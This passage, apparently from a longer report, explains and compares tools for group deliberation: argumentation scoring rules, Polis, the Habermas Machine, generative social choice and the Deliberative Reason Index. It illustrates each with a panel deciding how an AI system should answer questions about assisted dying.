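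The choice of rule can also change the result. In *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026) ran 30,000 random variations of a small two-option decision. DF-QuAD gave the same choice as two other popular rules between 81% and 85% of the time. OmouAI users can switch rules during a discussion to check whether a result is robust, but they can also try each rule until one gives the answer they want.

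They could do the same with a base score. Rago and colleagues show how to work backwards from a desired result to the base score that would produce it. In the ventilation example, setting the objection's base score to 0.05 would make the two options tie. Rago and colleagues add that this would be undesirable where manipulation is a concern, and it is a concern whenever the people setting the scores care about the outcome. A group can protect itself by agreeing on the rule and the scores before anyone runs the calculation, then reporting how far each score would have to move to reverse the decision.

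Some systems don't treat the calculation as final. In ARGORA, a language model also judges the discussion without being given the scores. If its judgment differs from the calculated result and its confidence is high enough, the program looks for a link whose removal would make the calculated result match the model's. Jin and colleagues report that ARGORA corrected more errors than it introduced on questions with known answers. In a dispute over values, though, the program would be disconnecting someone's argument because a language model reached a different conclusion.

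### One score for everyone, or a result for each ranking

Civit and colleagues convert a ranking of arguments into base scores so that people don't have to choose numbers. In their example, a robot feeds a person who cannot eat alone, and the robot has to choose between a slow and a fast pace. Eating fast carries a risk of choking, while eating slowly is boring and leaves less time with a visiting niece. When every argument has a base score of 0.5, the robot chooses the fast pace, by 0.505 to 0.5. For a person who puts safety first, it chooses the slow pace, by 0.54 to 0.45.

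Different results are no problem here, because the robot can feed each person at the pace they prefer. But a company that writes one rule for a chatbot with millions of users has to combine people's judgements. The simplest way is to average the panel's base scores and calculate once. If half the panel scored the objection about vulnerable people at 0.9 and half at 0.1, the average would be 0.5, a score nobody gave, and the final score for "Give a view" would be exactly 0.5.

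Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, calculate a separate map for each person, then join the maps at the options while keeping each person's reasons distinct. They use a different rule from DF-QuAD for this purpose because making a reason stronger does not always change DF-QuAD's result.

In one example, a hypothetical Israeli and Palestinian consider two possible clauses in a peace agreement: a halt to settlement building and Palestinian recognition of Israel. Each endorses only the clause that requires something of the other side. Both rank an agreement with the two clauses second out of the four possible combinations, and it ranks first on the joint map. This is a good result, because comparing only the clauses they endorse would have suggested that they had nothing in common.

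But the joint map also puts a second agreement, recognition without a halt to settlements, above 0.5, which places it in what Cavatorta and Rago call the zone of possible agreement. The Palestinian opposes both parts of this agreement and ranks it last. It qualifies because the Israeli's reasons for it are stronger than the Palestinian's reasons against it. Cavatorta and Rago note that negotiators could instead require an agreement to improve on the present situation for both sides. In this example, that test would keep the compromise and exclude the second agreement, but negotiators would need each person's separate result to apply it.

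Cavatorta and Rago also compared the method with a survey of 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians, who ranked 64 possible agreements. The calculated ranking matched the survey's moderately well, with a correlation of 0.45. However, it placed 63 of the 64 agreements above the present situation, while a majority of respondents preferred only 56 to it, so the method was little help in ruling out agreements. They also assume that people report their views truthfully. On a joint map, someone who exaggerates their reasons or hides their willingness to compromise can shift the result in their favor.

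People have less to gain from exaggerating when results are kept separate, because a person's score affects only their own result. Separate results also show what a disagreement depends on. If the panel agrees that the system has no views, "Give a view" is ruled out under all six rankings of the three values, and the choice between the other two positions depends only on whether the patient's choice matters more than avoiding influence. A single score for each position would not show that the panel had ruled out one position and narrowed its disagreement to that comparison.

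The number of possible rankings grows quickly, from six for three values to 40,320 for eight. But the members of a twelve-person panel hold at most twelve of them, and the facilitator can group members whose rankings lead to the same result. Some members will find that they can't rank their values, or that their ranking leads to a result they reject. They may then have to change the ranking or add an argument missing from the map.

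## Group statements and opinion clusters as alternatives to a map

Before a program can weigh the arguments on a map, someone has to record the reasons and link them to positions. Two well-known systems for group deliberation skip this step. Polis asks people to vote on short statements and looks for patterns in the votes. The Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind, drafts a statement for the group and searches for wording its members will endorse. Both require less work from participants than a map does, but neither records how a reason bears on a position.

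### Polis

Polis is open-source software from 2012. An organiser poses a question and supplies some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone else's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who include the software's developers, write in *Polis* that the lack of replies makes it harder for one person to drag a conversation off topic. Several governments have used Polis, and Anthropic has used it to gather principles for an AI model.

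Suppose the company consulting on assisted dying asks how an AI system should respond to people who raise the subject. Leila and Tom, two members of the public, join the people we have already met. A real conversation needs at least a few dozen participants, but six are enough to show the method:

| | "It should give its own view if asked." | "One system should not sway millions of people." | "It should always say how to reach a doctor." |
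|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Gareth | Agree | Not seen | Agree |
| Leila | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Piotr | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Hannah | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Tom | Disagree | Agree | Not seen |

Polis counts "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0, and fills in each missing vote with the average of the other votes on that statement. It then plots each person as a point in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the votes vary most. It sorts nearby points into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates people most clearly. Here, Ruth, Gareth and Leila would form one group, and Piotr, Hannah and Tom the other.

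To find common ground, Polis estimates agreement in each group as (1 + number of "agree" votes) / (2 + number of votes), and multiplies the estimates. The statement about reaching a doctor scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, while the one about giving a view scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

Multiplying protects smaller groups. If one group has 80 people and another has 20, a statement that everyone in the large group supports and everyone in the small group opposes has 80% support overall but scores only 0.04. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.47, so Polis ranks it far higher.

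In 2015, the vTaiwan project used Polis to discuss how Taiwan should regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed some statements and the software dropped people who had cast fewer than seven votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants. These participants split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it, but both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance, and nearly everyone saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport services generally. The wording of statements mattered a great deal. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed such distinctions.

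### What the votes leave out

In the table, Piotr and Hannah vote identically. Piotr worries about one company's influence on public opinion, while Hannah thinks no machine should ever advise anyone about ending a life. If many small organisations ran their own systems, Piotr might drop his objection, but Hannah would not. Polis cannot show this difference unless they vote differently on a statement. They might do so on "It should refuse to discuss the subject", but only if someone submits it, the moderators allow it and enough people see it.

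*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with 100 or more participants. In the typical open-ended conversation, where the pool of statements kept growing, moderators rejected 30% of participants' statements, and the typical participant voted on only about 15% of the statements available. Organisers also have a large influence at the start, since they wrote a median of 23 statements before anyone else voted.

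The groups depend partly on the software. Of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a reported number of groups, 85 had two. He recalculated the number from the final votes for 112 conversations and got a different answer for 42 of them, usually a higher one. Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, and the published data include only the last result, so he could not reproduce the groups. Gelauff does not claim that his numbers are better. But when an organiser announces that the public has split into two camps, the split may be due as much to how the software calculates groups as to what people think.

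Grossi objects to filling in missing votes because it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. In the table, Gareth didn't vote on the statement about swaying millions. Polis would give him the average vote, +0.2, and so treat him as leaning slightly towards the statement, although the two people who otherwise voted as he did both rejected it. Grossi also points out that the usual way of forming groups can leave some people far from the centre of the group that is supposed to represent them. Better methods exist for both problems, so these are faults in the current version of Polis rather than in the idea of voting on statements.

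### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Its users write paragraphs instead of voting on short statements. If the assisted dying panel used it, the process would go as follows:

1. **Write.** Ruth, Piotr and Hannah each write a paragraph in private, giving their view and their reasons.
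2. **Draft.** A language model reads the paragraphs and writes a set of candidate statements for the group.
3. **Predict.** A second model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. **Count.** A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and produces a shortlist. The members rank the shortlist themselves, and the same rule picks the winner. Near-identical candidates do not split the vote.
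5. **Criticise.** Each member comments on the winner in private. The machine drafts new candidates in the light of the comments, and the members rank those too.

The third step is the main difference from Polis. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that the machine infers a table of people's preferences, whereas Polis collects one. The candidates that reach the panel have therefore already won an election based on inferred preferences rather than actual votes.

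The winning statement might be: "Patients deserve honest answers and should never feel pressure. The system should explain the main views and help people find a doctor." Ruth could endorse it for its honesty, Piotr for its balance and Hannah for its warning about pressure. It doesn't specify what the system should do if a patient then asks, "But what do you think?", which the chair wanted to know.

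### The 2024 study

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Most worked in groups of about five and spent around 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

One experiment compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, the researchers randomly chose one of six members to write group statements, gave that person some training and offered a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for their greater length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings of how fairly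 the statements summarised opinions and whether they included the minority's view did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

This is a modest advantage over amateur mediators, who had no chance to revise their statements after hearing criticism. In other experiments, participants preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one between 64% and 68% of the time. A further test showed that this was not just because the revised statement came later, since participants also preferred statements from a version of the machine that was given their criticisms to statements from a version that was not.

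The groups became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group that split 80 to 20 scored 60. The average score rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to this happening in one discussion out of five. In one set of groups, the share of discussions that ended with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

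Agreement did not change when 372 other participants rated their fellow members' opinions instead of group statements, so reading one another's opinions was not enough to produce this effect. But the effect may come from mediation rather than from AI. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in discussions where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's.

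To measure how much weight the statements gave to minorities, the researchers used embeddings to place each text on a line from "agree" to "disagree". The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. The first statements gave its position a weight of 0.29 and the revised statements gave it 0.36, so the machine did respond to minority criticism. However, this method measures which side a statement leans towards, not whose reasons it contains. Piotr and Hannah both oppose giving a view, and a statement that used only Piotr's reasons could score as well as one that used both of theirs.

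The majority side also grew more often (in 29% to 32% of discussions) than the minority side did (in 20% to 26%). Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved towards the majority because they had seen more statements that favoured it.

Finally, 200 people chosen to reflect the British population used the machine in an online citizens' assembly, which met for an hour a week for three weeks. On five of the nine questions, groups that had no contact with one another tended to move in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers take this as a sign that discussion leads people to shared conclusions, and they found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction groups moved. But the same program mediated every group, and in the charity study, facilitators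 shifted donations even when given neutral instructions. To rule out steering by the machine, researchers would need groups that discussed the same nine questions without it.

### Endorsement and reasoning

Critics of the Habermas Machine mostly accept these results but dispute what they show. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues that finding a consensus among people who never interact is not deliberation. He imagines citizens in separate pods, each dealing only with the machine. He says that disagreement and emotion help people understand what others value, and that the machine removes the encounters in which this happens. He also notes that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another.

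*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two related criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas did not make consensus the organising goal of discussion, so a machine that optimises for consensus may work against deliberation as he understood it. Oleart and Palomo Hernández object that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. The paper concludes that participants need to be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them.

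The critics are right about the measure. Ruth might endorse a statement because she has understood Hannah's objection, because the wording is vague enough to suit her, or because she wants to finish, and each endorsement would count equally. Still, participants also wrote reasons and criticised drafts that drew on other people's reasons, and many said afterwards that they had learned about other views. Whether this indirect exchange counts as deliberation depends partly on the definition. Whether someone like Ruth could now explain Hannah's objection is an empirical question, which the study did not test.

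An issue map shows that somebody recorded a reason, but not whether anyone else considered it. Asking participants to write out an opponent's reasons would test this for both maps and group statements.

Grossi raises a different concern, transparency. Nobody can practically retrace how a language model arrives at a sentence, so nobody can fully justify that sentence to a participant who objects to it. He thinks a simpler algorithm may be preferable for important decisions, even if its results are somewhat worse. Polis is closer to that kind of algorithm, although Gelauff could not reproduce its groups. Polis could fix this by saving the result of each calculation, but saving more data would not make a language model's reasoning easy to follow.

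### The developers' own assessment

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the machine's developers think it can and cannot do. They see scale as its main promise, since a human mediator could not combine a thousand written opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would produce a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then for everyone, and residents could inspect the statements at every level. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and it could lose uncommon views early. If one resident in 20 held a particular view, about 60 of the 100 tables would have nobody to express it.

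They acknowledge several other problems:

- A machine that seeks endorsement from a large and varied group may produce short, bland statements.
- People may misstate their opinions to pull the result their way, especially when the decision is real.
- The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or express themselves less clearly.
- People who never meet may not build the trust they need to carry out what they have agreed.

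The developers propose showing participants the predictions made about them so that they can correct mistakes, but this would help only if people checked the predictions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Users can edit anything their agent has written for them, but only eight of 91 had ever revised an opinion.

HABERMOLT also provides some evidence about blandness. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of turning the same opinions into one statement. The website's own method, a vote over candidate statements much like the Habermas Machine's, produced the most representative statements. However, two AI judges gave these statements average scores of only 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 but were less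 representative. The test covered ten deliberations and no people judged the results, so the figures are rough. The conflict makes sense, because naming who must do what gives people something to reject.

### A slate of statements

A group that cannot agree on one statement could publish several. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, offers ways to choose a set of statements, or slate, that gives each body of opinion its fair share. Under one standard that Grossi describes, a subgroup that makes up two-fifths of the participants and agrees on at least two statements should get two places in a slate of five.

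Suppose 60 of 100 residents approve of one set of statements and the other 40 approve of a different set. If the organisers picked the five most popular statements, the 60 would get all five. A proportional rule instead gives each person's first approved statement on the slate one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. It then chooses the slate with the most points:

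| Places for the 60 | Places for the 40 | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 137 |
| 4 | 1 | 165 |
| 3 | 2 | 170 |
| 2 | 3 | 163 |

The winning three-to-two split matches the group sizes. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary based on social choice methods than by the one from Polis.

Generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced, extends this idea to opinions that people write in their own words. A language model drafts statements and predicts who would support them, and the method aims to guarantee proportional representation in the resulting slate. The guarantee is only as reliable as those predictions. In a slate of five, only views shared by at least a fifth of the participants are guaranteed a place, so Hannah's absolute objection could be left out if it had 10% support.

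### Comparison with an issue map

| | Issue map | Polis | Habermas Machine | Generative social choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort** | A long meeting with a skilled mapper, or careful posting online | About four minutes of voting | About 15 minutes of writing and ranking per question | Writing an opinion |
| **Scale** | A dozen people in a room, a few hundred with moderators | More than 33,000 people in one conversation | Groups of about five, more in principle | Large groups in principle |
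| **Visible reasons** | Each reason sits under a position | Only those that someone puts in a statement | Those that survive in the final text | Those that the chosen statements include |
| **Traceability** | An entry can link to the speaker's words | Organisers can publish the votes, but others may not be able to reproduce the groups | No link from a sentence to the opinions behind it | Predicted supporters for each statement |
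| **Dissent** | A separate position or objection, even for one person | A separate group, if enough people vote alike | A phrase in the statement, or a criticism that changes it | A separate statement, if enough people share the view |

A map takes the most work of these methods, and much of the extra work goes into recording why people hold their views. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the group will use the result. Polis may be enough for a city that wants to know which transport rules most residents could accept. But a company that writes a rule for an AI system will probably have to revise it. If the company learned two years later that most people now consult several competing systems, it could see from a map that this weakens Piotr's objection but not Hannah's. With only the votes or a group statement, it would have to ask everyone again.

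Group statements and opinion clusters show how many people hold a view, which an argument map does not. For a decision that affects millions of users, the company needs to know this as well as people's reasons.

### Mapping the reasons behind a cluster

Some organisers already combine voting with discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a process that starts with a vote in Polis. Moderators show participants the opinion groups, invite people from different groups to explain their reasoning, and then have everyone vote again on the same statements. Comparing the two votes shows how far opinions moved, but not which reasons moved them. A facilitator who mapped the discussion could record the reasons people heard between the votes.

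For the consultation on assisted dying, the facilitator could turn the statement that divides the groups most, "It should give its own view if asked", into an issue. She would then ask several people from each group why they voted as they did. Piotr's and Hannah's answers would go on the map as separate objections, and she could write a new statement for each. When everyone voted on those, the company would learn how many of those who had voted alike shared Piotr's reason, how many shared Hannah's and how many had another. Asking voters for their reasons is more direct than having a program infer them from the wording of the statements, as Bhatia and Sukthankar's does.

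Organisers who wait until voting closes to ask participants for their reasons will miss most people, since only about 8.5% of participants in Gelauff's data returned for a second session. Organisers could instead ask for a one-sentence reason straight after a vote on a divisive statement. Even one question would noticeably lengthen a four-minute visit, so it would make sense to ask only a random sample of voters in each group.

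A group statement could also be linked to a map. The Habermas Machine's developers point out that users could ask it for a statement of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and that a human facilitator could edit its drafts. Each disagreement could then become an issue on the map, linked to the paragraphs people originally wrote. Hannah could endorse the statement as a fair account of the discussion, and readers could still find her objection in her own words.

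## How disagreement is flattened, and how the loss can be measured

Flattening is the loss of real differences of view when a discussion becomes a map, a summary or a group statement. Readers can find Hannah's objection in her own words only if it survives this step. Flattening is easy to miss because a flattened record is often clearer and calmer than the original discussion.

### What a record can lose

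Condensing a discussion always discards something. A mapper can put two statements in one box without harm if they give the same reason in different words. The loss matters when the discarded difference could change what the group decides, now or when it returns to the question.

A mapper can flatten disagreement by merging claims that rest on different values, or by counting people as agreeing because they chose the same option. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) gives an example in which three AI agents, answering a medical question as a group, had to describe an asymmetry in a skull. Two took a sign to mean that a bone had rotated to the right, and the third took the same sign to mean it had rotated to the left. All three then chose the same answer, so anyone who saw only the answers would have thought the group was unanimous.

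Piotr and Hannah oppose letting the system give its view for different reasons, both of which may be sound. Nobody can say which of them, if either, is wrong, whereas an anatomist could say which agents had misread the skull.

A record can also drop a view because few people hold it. If ten of 5,000 comments raise the same objection, a one-page summary may have no room for it. Readers can't spot this loss by checking the summary, since every sentence in it may be accurate.

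Vague wording loses a disagreement even when everyone's view is mentioned, as in the statement the Habermas Machine might write for the panel. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), which describes training AI agents to negotiate, includes a useful test for this. A separate model judges whether two agents have really agreed, and it is instructed to answer "no" if they agreed on vague principles without specific actions or if one of them gave in unwillingly.

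People also give in unwillingly or stop arguing. In *Better Together?* (2024), groups of people without technical training discussed AI systems for public use. In one group, a participant's remark that AI was inevitable prompted a quick decision that ignored the remaining disagreement, though the minutes of that meeting would record a consensus.

### Testimony and stories

Some contributions never reach the record because they don't look like arguments. The political theorist Iris Marion Young made this a central criticism of deliberative democracy, notably in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). She argued that a meeting can admit everyone and still exclude some of them, if participants take only calm, general and well-ordered argument seriously. People who learned to speak that way at school or at work then have an advantage unrelated to the quality of their reasons. Young wanted storytelling,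 rhetoric and even greetings to count as political communication, because they help people understand situations they have never been in.

Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, makes a similar point about vocabulary. Specialists turn "how quickly cracks grow in glass" into "glass crack growth rate", which is handy for them but hides how the words relate. People often don't take an idea seriously until it is expressed in such terms. Sharoff also describes a project that assessed European Parliament and United Nations documents for readers such as migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. Between 92% and 96% of the sentences needed simplifying.

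Argument maps are especially vulnerable to Young's criticism because they consist of short, general statements. The participants in *Better Together?* who disagreed about a public AI system mostly drew on their own lives rather than on the explanations the researchers had given them. A mapper who kept only general claims would have discarded much of what they said.

Sharoff suggests that language models could help by turning personal stories into structured arguments, so that institutions take them seriously. This would get more people's points onto a map, but it accepts the rule that Young objected to, because a story would still count only after being turned into an argument. Gareth describes his mother asking a chatbot for help and receiving a list. A program might turn this into "Patients need direct answers", which an official could reject with a statistic about how many patients prefer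 lists. It would be harder to dismiss what happened to Gareth's mother, and only his account prompts the question of why she was asking a chatbot at all. It is therefore safer to add a structured version to the story than to replace the story with it.

### How well summaries cover unusual views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides the largest set of measurements of how language models treat rare opinions. The researchers built a collection called DeliberationBank in three stages:

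1. They asked 3,000 people in the United States to write an opinion on one of ten questions about technology, social media or public policy, with 300 people per question.
2. Five language models summarised batches of these opinions, producing 750 summaries.
3. A further 4,500 people each wrote an opinion of their own and then judged a summary on the same question. They rated how well it represented their opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it would be suitable for making policy.

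The researchers used these judgements to train a small program, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. They then had it score summaries by 18 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from ten to about 100, but not beyond that. A consultation that collects thousands of comments may therefore gain little by giving them all to a model at once.

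To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. In one analysis, they defined the minority as people who thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented these people less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. In a second analysis, a program picked out opinions whose content was unlike the rest, and the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 or 0.002.

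The largest of these gaps is about the size of the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models. By choosing the best model, an organiser could therefore gain less for the average participant than someone with an unusual view might lose.

The two definitions picked out groups of people that overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt alone had written about using AI as a judgement-free place to talk about trauma, although many others had also mentioned AI as a source of support. Another person argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. Hardly anyone else said this, but the writer did not feel unusual. Asking people whether they belong to a minority and searching for rare arguments will therefore each miss many of the people the other method finds.

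The case study covers only two questions, and its scores came from DeliberationJudge rather than from people. DeliberationJudge's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.48, which is moderate, though far better than the general-purpose models the researchers tried. It might also give low scores to hesitant or odd opinions whatever the summary contained, and the random comparison does not rule this out. Still, the result is consistent with other research. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites several studies to support its statement that minority views are often underrepresented in models' summaries and in their training text.

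Some of the gap is also unavoidable in a summary of fixed length, which can't give one person's view as much space as a view that hundreds share. The gap is less justified in an argument map, where adding a box for a rare objection takes little extra space.

### Meta-consensus

People sometimes stop disagreeing for good reasons. If Piotr hears Ruth's argument and changes his mind, a record that shows them agreeing is accurate. A measure of flattening would be equally misleading if it counted all agreement as a loss or all agreement as a success.

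Meta-consensus, as the political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer define it, avoids both mistakes. It requires people to share an understanding of which considerations matter and how those considerations bear on the options.

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a trusted environmentalist whose group expects her to oppose nuclear power because of its risks. She supports it instead, explaining that she now considers climate change the greater danger. Someone who weighs the two risks differently can still oppose nuclear power, but both now know what they disagree about. Niemeyer and colleagues think even deeply divided societies can reach this kind of understanding. In Northern Ireland, for example, people can accept that the other side has valid reasons for its British or Irish identity without sharing that identity.

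### The Deliberative Reason Index

Niemeyer and Veri devised the Deliberative Reason Index to measure how close a group has come to meta-consensus. In a private survey before and after they deliberate, participants say how far they agree with 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a handful of options. The index compares every pair of participants, whose rankings should be about as similar as their views of the considerations.

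A shortened survey of the assisted dying panel shows how this works. Each member ranks four considerations and three options, with 1 for the statement they most agree with or the option they like best:

| | Ruth | Piotr | Hannah |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Considerations** | | | |
| Hiding a view is dishonest. | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The choice belongs to the patient. | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| People who feel they are a burden may be swayed. | 3 | 3 | 1 |
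| One system should not sway millions. | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Options** | | | |
| Give a view | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Lay out the main views | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Decline | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. For n items, where d is the difference between the two ranks that an item received, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

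Ruth and Piotr differ by three places on two of the considerations and agree on the other two. The squared differences add up to 18, so their correlation is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. The other correlations come from the same formula:

| Pair | Considerations | Options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Piotr | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ruth and Hannah | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Piotr and Hannah | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

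The average gap is 0.2, so the index, which is 1 minus that gap, is 0.8. This is a high score for a group whose members all want different things. Ruth and Hannah rank the options in opposite orders, but they also see the considerations very differently, so their disagreement makes sense.

If all three had ranked the considerations as Hannah does, but still ranked the options as in the table, each pair would have a correlation of 1 on the considerations, the gaps would be 1.5, 2 and 0.5, and the index would fall to −0.33. The considerations would no longer explain why they disagree. The three people might be following a party or a friend, or the survey might have left out the consideration that divides them.

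### A mistake in a printed formula

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the index as 1 minus twice the average gap, with a range of −1 to 1. The formula and the range can't both be right, because the gap can be as large as 2, when two people agree completely on the considerations but rank the options in opposite orders. The printed formula can therefore fall to −3, and it would give −1.67 for the imagined version of the panel.

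The extra 2 probably comes from a difference in how researchers measure the gap. Niemeyer and colleagues plot each pair on a graph, with agreement on considerations along one axis and agreement on options along the other. They measure the shortest distance from the pair's point to the diagonal where the two are equal. This distance, D, is the gap divided by √2. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026) gives the formula as (λ − 2D̄)/λ, where D̄ is the average distance and λ is the largest value the average could take. If λ is √2, the largest distance for a single pair, this simplifies to 1 minus the average gap, which runs from −1 to 1.

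If Flechtner used the printed formula for both language models and people, the mistake doubled both gains and left their ratio unchanged, so it does not undermine his comparison of the two.

Veri's paper examines a different weakness of the index, which can make a group look consistent when its members answer at random. Their correlations tend to be close to zero for both considerations and options, so the gap between the two is small. In his simulations, random answers scored about 0.39 in groups of 30 and 0.68 in groups of 100. He computed the correlations across respondents rather than between pairs of people, so these figures may not apply exactly to the method described above. He proposes a correction that brings the random scores close to zero and barely changes those of real assemblies. The score of an assembly in the Swiss city of Winterthur rose from 0.22 to 0.54 on the original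 index and from 0.22 to 0.52 on the corrected one.

Veri's printed correction also mistakenly shrinks the distances of weakly correlated pairs, which would raise the index instead of lowering it. The manual for the public software, *Package {deliberr}*, lists both an original and an adjusted formula. Anyone who reports the index should say which formula they used and publish the code.

### What the index has shown about people

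Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 deliberative forums, and it rose in 16 of them. The most dramatic case was a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, who considered options for a rough road through the Daintree rainforest, ranging from sealing it to closing it. Before deliberating, they agreed more about the considerations than about the options, and the index was −0.07. The researchers blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmental and development campaigners. By the end, the index had risen to 0.49.

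In a Swedish study, two groups that deliberated improved substantially, while a third group that only completed the survey twice did not. Across the 19 forums, the index rose most where participants had first worked out their own rules for the discussion. Where they had not and the issue was complex, expecting the result to affect policy directly may even have made their reasoning worse. This is a problem for a company or government that wants a panel's decision to count, though spending some time on ground rules is an easy remedy.

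A rising index does not prove that people reasoned well together. Niemeyer and colleagues concede that it would also rise if social pressure made everyone conform on both considerations and options. They argue that this did not happen, because people who still disagreed on both also became more consistent, and everyone answered the survey in private.

The survey can itself flatten a disagreement. If it had a single statement about "autonomy", Ruth and Piotr could give it the same rating while meaning different things. In their chapter *Deliberative Reason Index* (2022), Niemeyer and Veri recommend several pilot tests to check that the statements cover what matters, and say the method works best alongside interviews and other interpretive work. A high score also doesn't mean the map is good, because the index measures the people. Their score could rise because they talked for two days, even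 if a program recorded their discussion badly.

### When language models deliberate alone

Flechtner used the index to test whether groups of language models deliberate as people do. In each of 1,980 runs, five AI agents completed the same surveys as members of real citizens' assemblies. The runs covered 12 topics, including climate policy, healthcare and bioethics. In two-thirds of the runs, the agents discussed the topic for two rounds between the surveys, while in the rest they answered twice without discussion. The agents ran on models from five families, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded.

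The discussions looked good. An automatic measure of justification, respect and engagement gave them 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for a human forum. The surveys gave a different picture:

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between members' answers at the start | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that difference after discussion | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |
| Gain in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |

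The agents began with about a third of the variety found among people. Mixing models from different companies raised the figure only to about 9.5. People's answers moved closer together when they talked, while the agents' answers moved slightly apart.

The agents' gain of 0.029 came from runs with detailed instructions on how to deliberate well, and it was hard to distinguish from zero once Flechtner allowed for differences between topics. The gain was largest, about 0.24, on a local question about a bridge. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner advises caution about results for single topics, but the pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants models to stand in for people on contested values, because the agents did worst on such questions.

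Flechtner also gave the agents different starting views in 60 further runs, basing each agent's profile on the answers of a group of real participants. This raised the initial variety to 27.7, above the human level, but the index did not improve. People's preferences had mostly converged, whereas the agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the options. Flechtner interprets this as a sign that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their preferences, though the trial was small.

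These experiments tested models deliberating without people or argument maps, so the results don't show whether a map drawn by a model would help or harm a human group. They are more relevant to systems such as OmouAI, where AI personas supply the arguments. If such a system produces a balanced map with few real conflicts, that may be because the personas never disagreed much.

They also show that a polite, well-justified transcript proves little. Flechtner suggests that giving the Habermas Machine's users the index's survey before and after they use it could help show whether they endorse a statement because they have understood one another.

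### The case for keeping conflict open

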